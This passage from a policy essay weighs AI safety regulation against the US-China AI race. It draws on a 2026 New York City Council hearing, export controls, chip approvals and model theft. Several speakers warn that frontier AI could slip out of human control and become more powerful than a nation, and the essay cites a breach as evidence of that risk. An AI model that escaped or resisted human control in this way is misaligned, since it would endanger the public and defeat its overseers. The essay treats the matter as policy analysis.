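The strongest reply came from outside Congress, when the New York City Council questioned AI companies and their former employees on October 5, 2026. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked how to balance developing frontier models against the technology race with China. Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that China was not the only potential adversary. He thought there was a reasonably high chance that American companies were building another one at home. "Misaligned AI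 is everyone's adversary," he said, adding that it might one day be more powerful than China (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’*, 2026).

If the winner may lose control of what it has built, as Turner warned, then winning the competition with China also carries a risk, and haste increases it. Members usually leave this risk out and argue that the United States will be safe if it wins and unsafe if it loses. The breach of Hugging Face is evidence of the risk of losing control, though the damage was limited. Turner's claim that an AI could become more powerful than a country is a judgment about the future, and Turner gave no calculation to support it.

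His reply does not settle which risk is greater. A Chinese developer could also lose control of its AI, as Tokuda pointed out in 2025, and an American slowdown would not prevent that. Someone who believes American companies are more careful could therefore accept everything Turner said and still want them to build advanced AI first. That position depends on American companies using their lead to take precautions, but at the same hearing the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon called their conduct extremely reckless.

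Menin asked the four companies at the hearing to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that 1 percent would be as unacceptable as 20. She said the company should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Taken literally, that standard would require a developer to stop whenever it could not make the case, whatever China was doing.

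Members cannot make this comparison properly without estimates, but an example with invented numbers shows what it requires. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance that China takes the lead by five. Opposing the rule makes sense only if Chinese leadership would be at least a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. A reasonable person could believe that about an attack near the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths, but it is much harder to believe about a lasting loss of human control. If the rule does not raise China's chances, members do not need to make the comparison, which is why the fourth premise has so little bearing on incident reporting.

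### Other ways to protect the lead

Few members said outright that light regulation was the only way to stay ahead. But the competition argument depends on that premise, because a country that can protect its lead by other means can accept some delay at home. Huang came closest to defending the premise when he said that export controls had not slowed China.

Many of the members most worried about China did not share his view. Moolenaar opened the 2025 House hearing by saying that American hardware and software were fueling China's AI ambitions, and he promoted his bill to track advanced chips (U.S. Congress, 2025). Testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that December, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers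 and would benefit from tighter controls, but Chinese executives have themselves complained of a chip shortage.

The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in 2025 and 2026 while chip controls were in force, which is less encouraging for supporters of the controls. This suggests that chip controls alone will not preserve a long lead. It does not show how far behind Chinese developers would be without them, especially since smugglers and foreign data centers supplied a good deal of computing power. According to thezvi, Kimi K3 owed part of its ability to distillation from Claude, so protecting American models from copying would also help.

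In the earlier example, if such measures slowed Chinese research by 10 percent, the United States would gain 2.4 months over two years, twice what it lost through rules that slowed its own research by 5 percent. Slowing Chinese research by a little over 4 percent would make up for a one-month test. To offset the cut in research computing, controls would have to slow Chinese research by more than half, even under the milder assumption, and nothing in the evidence on chips suggests they could.

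By the same reasoning, a government that wants to protect the lead has to examine its own export decisions before it blames safety rules. If all 879,000 chips that the administration approved for Chinese companies had arrived, they would have helped China's developers more directly than any American law on incident reports. Theft could erase the lead even faster, because a competitor that received a company's stolen best model would catch up at once. A law requiring better security would take some time and money, but it could protect far more of the lead than it used up.
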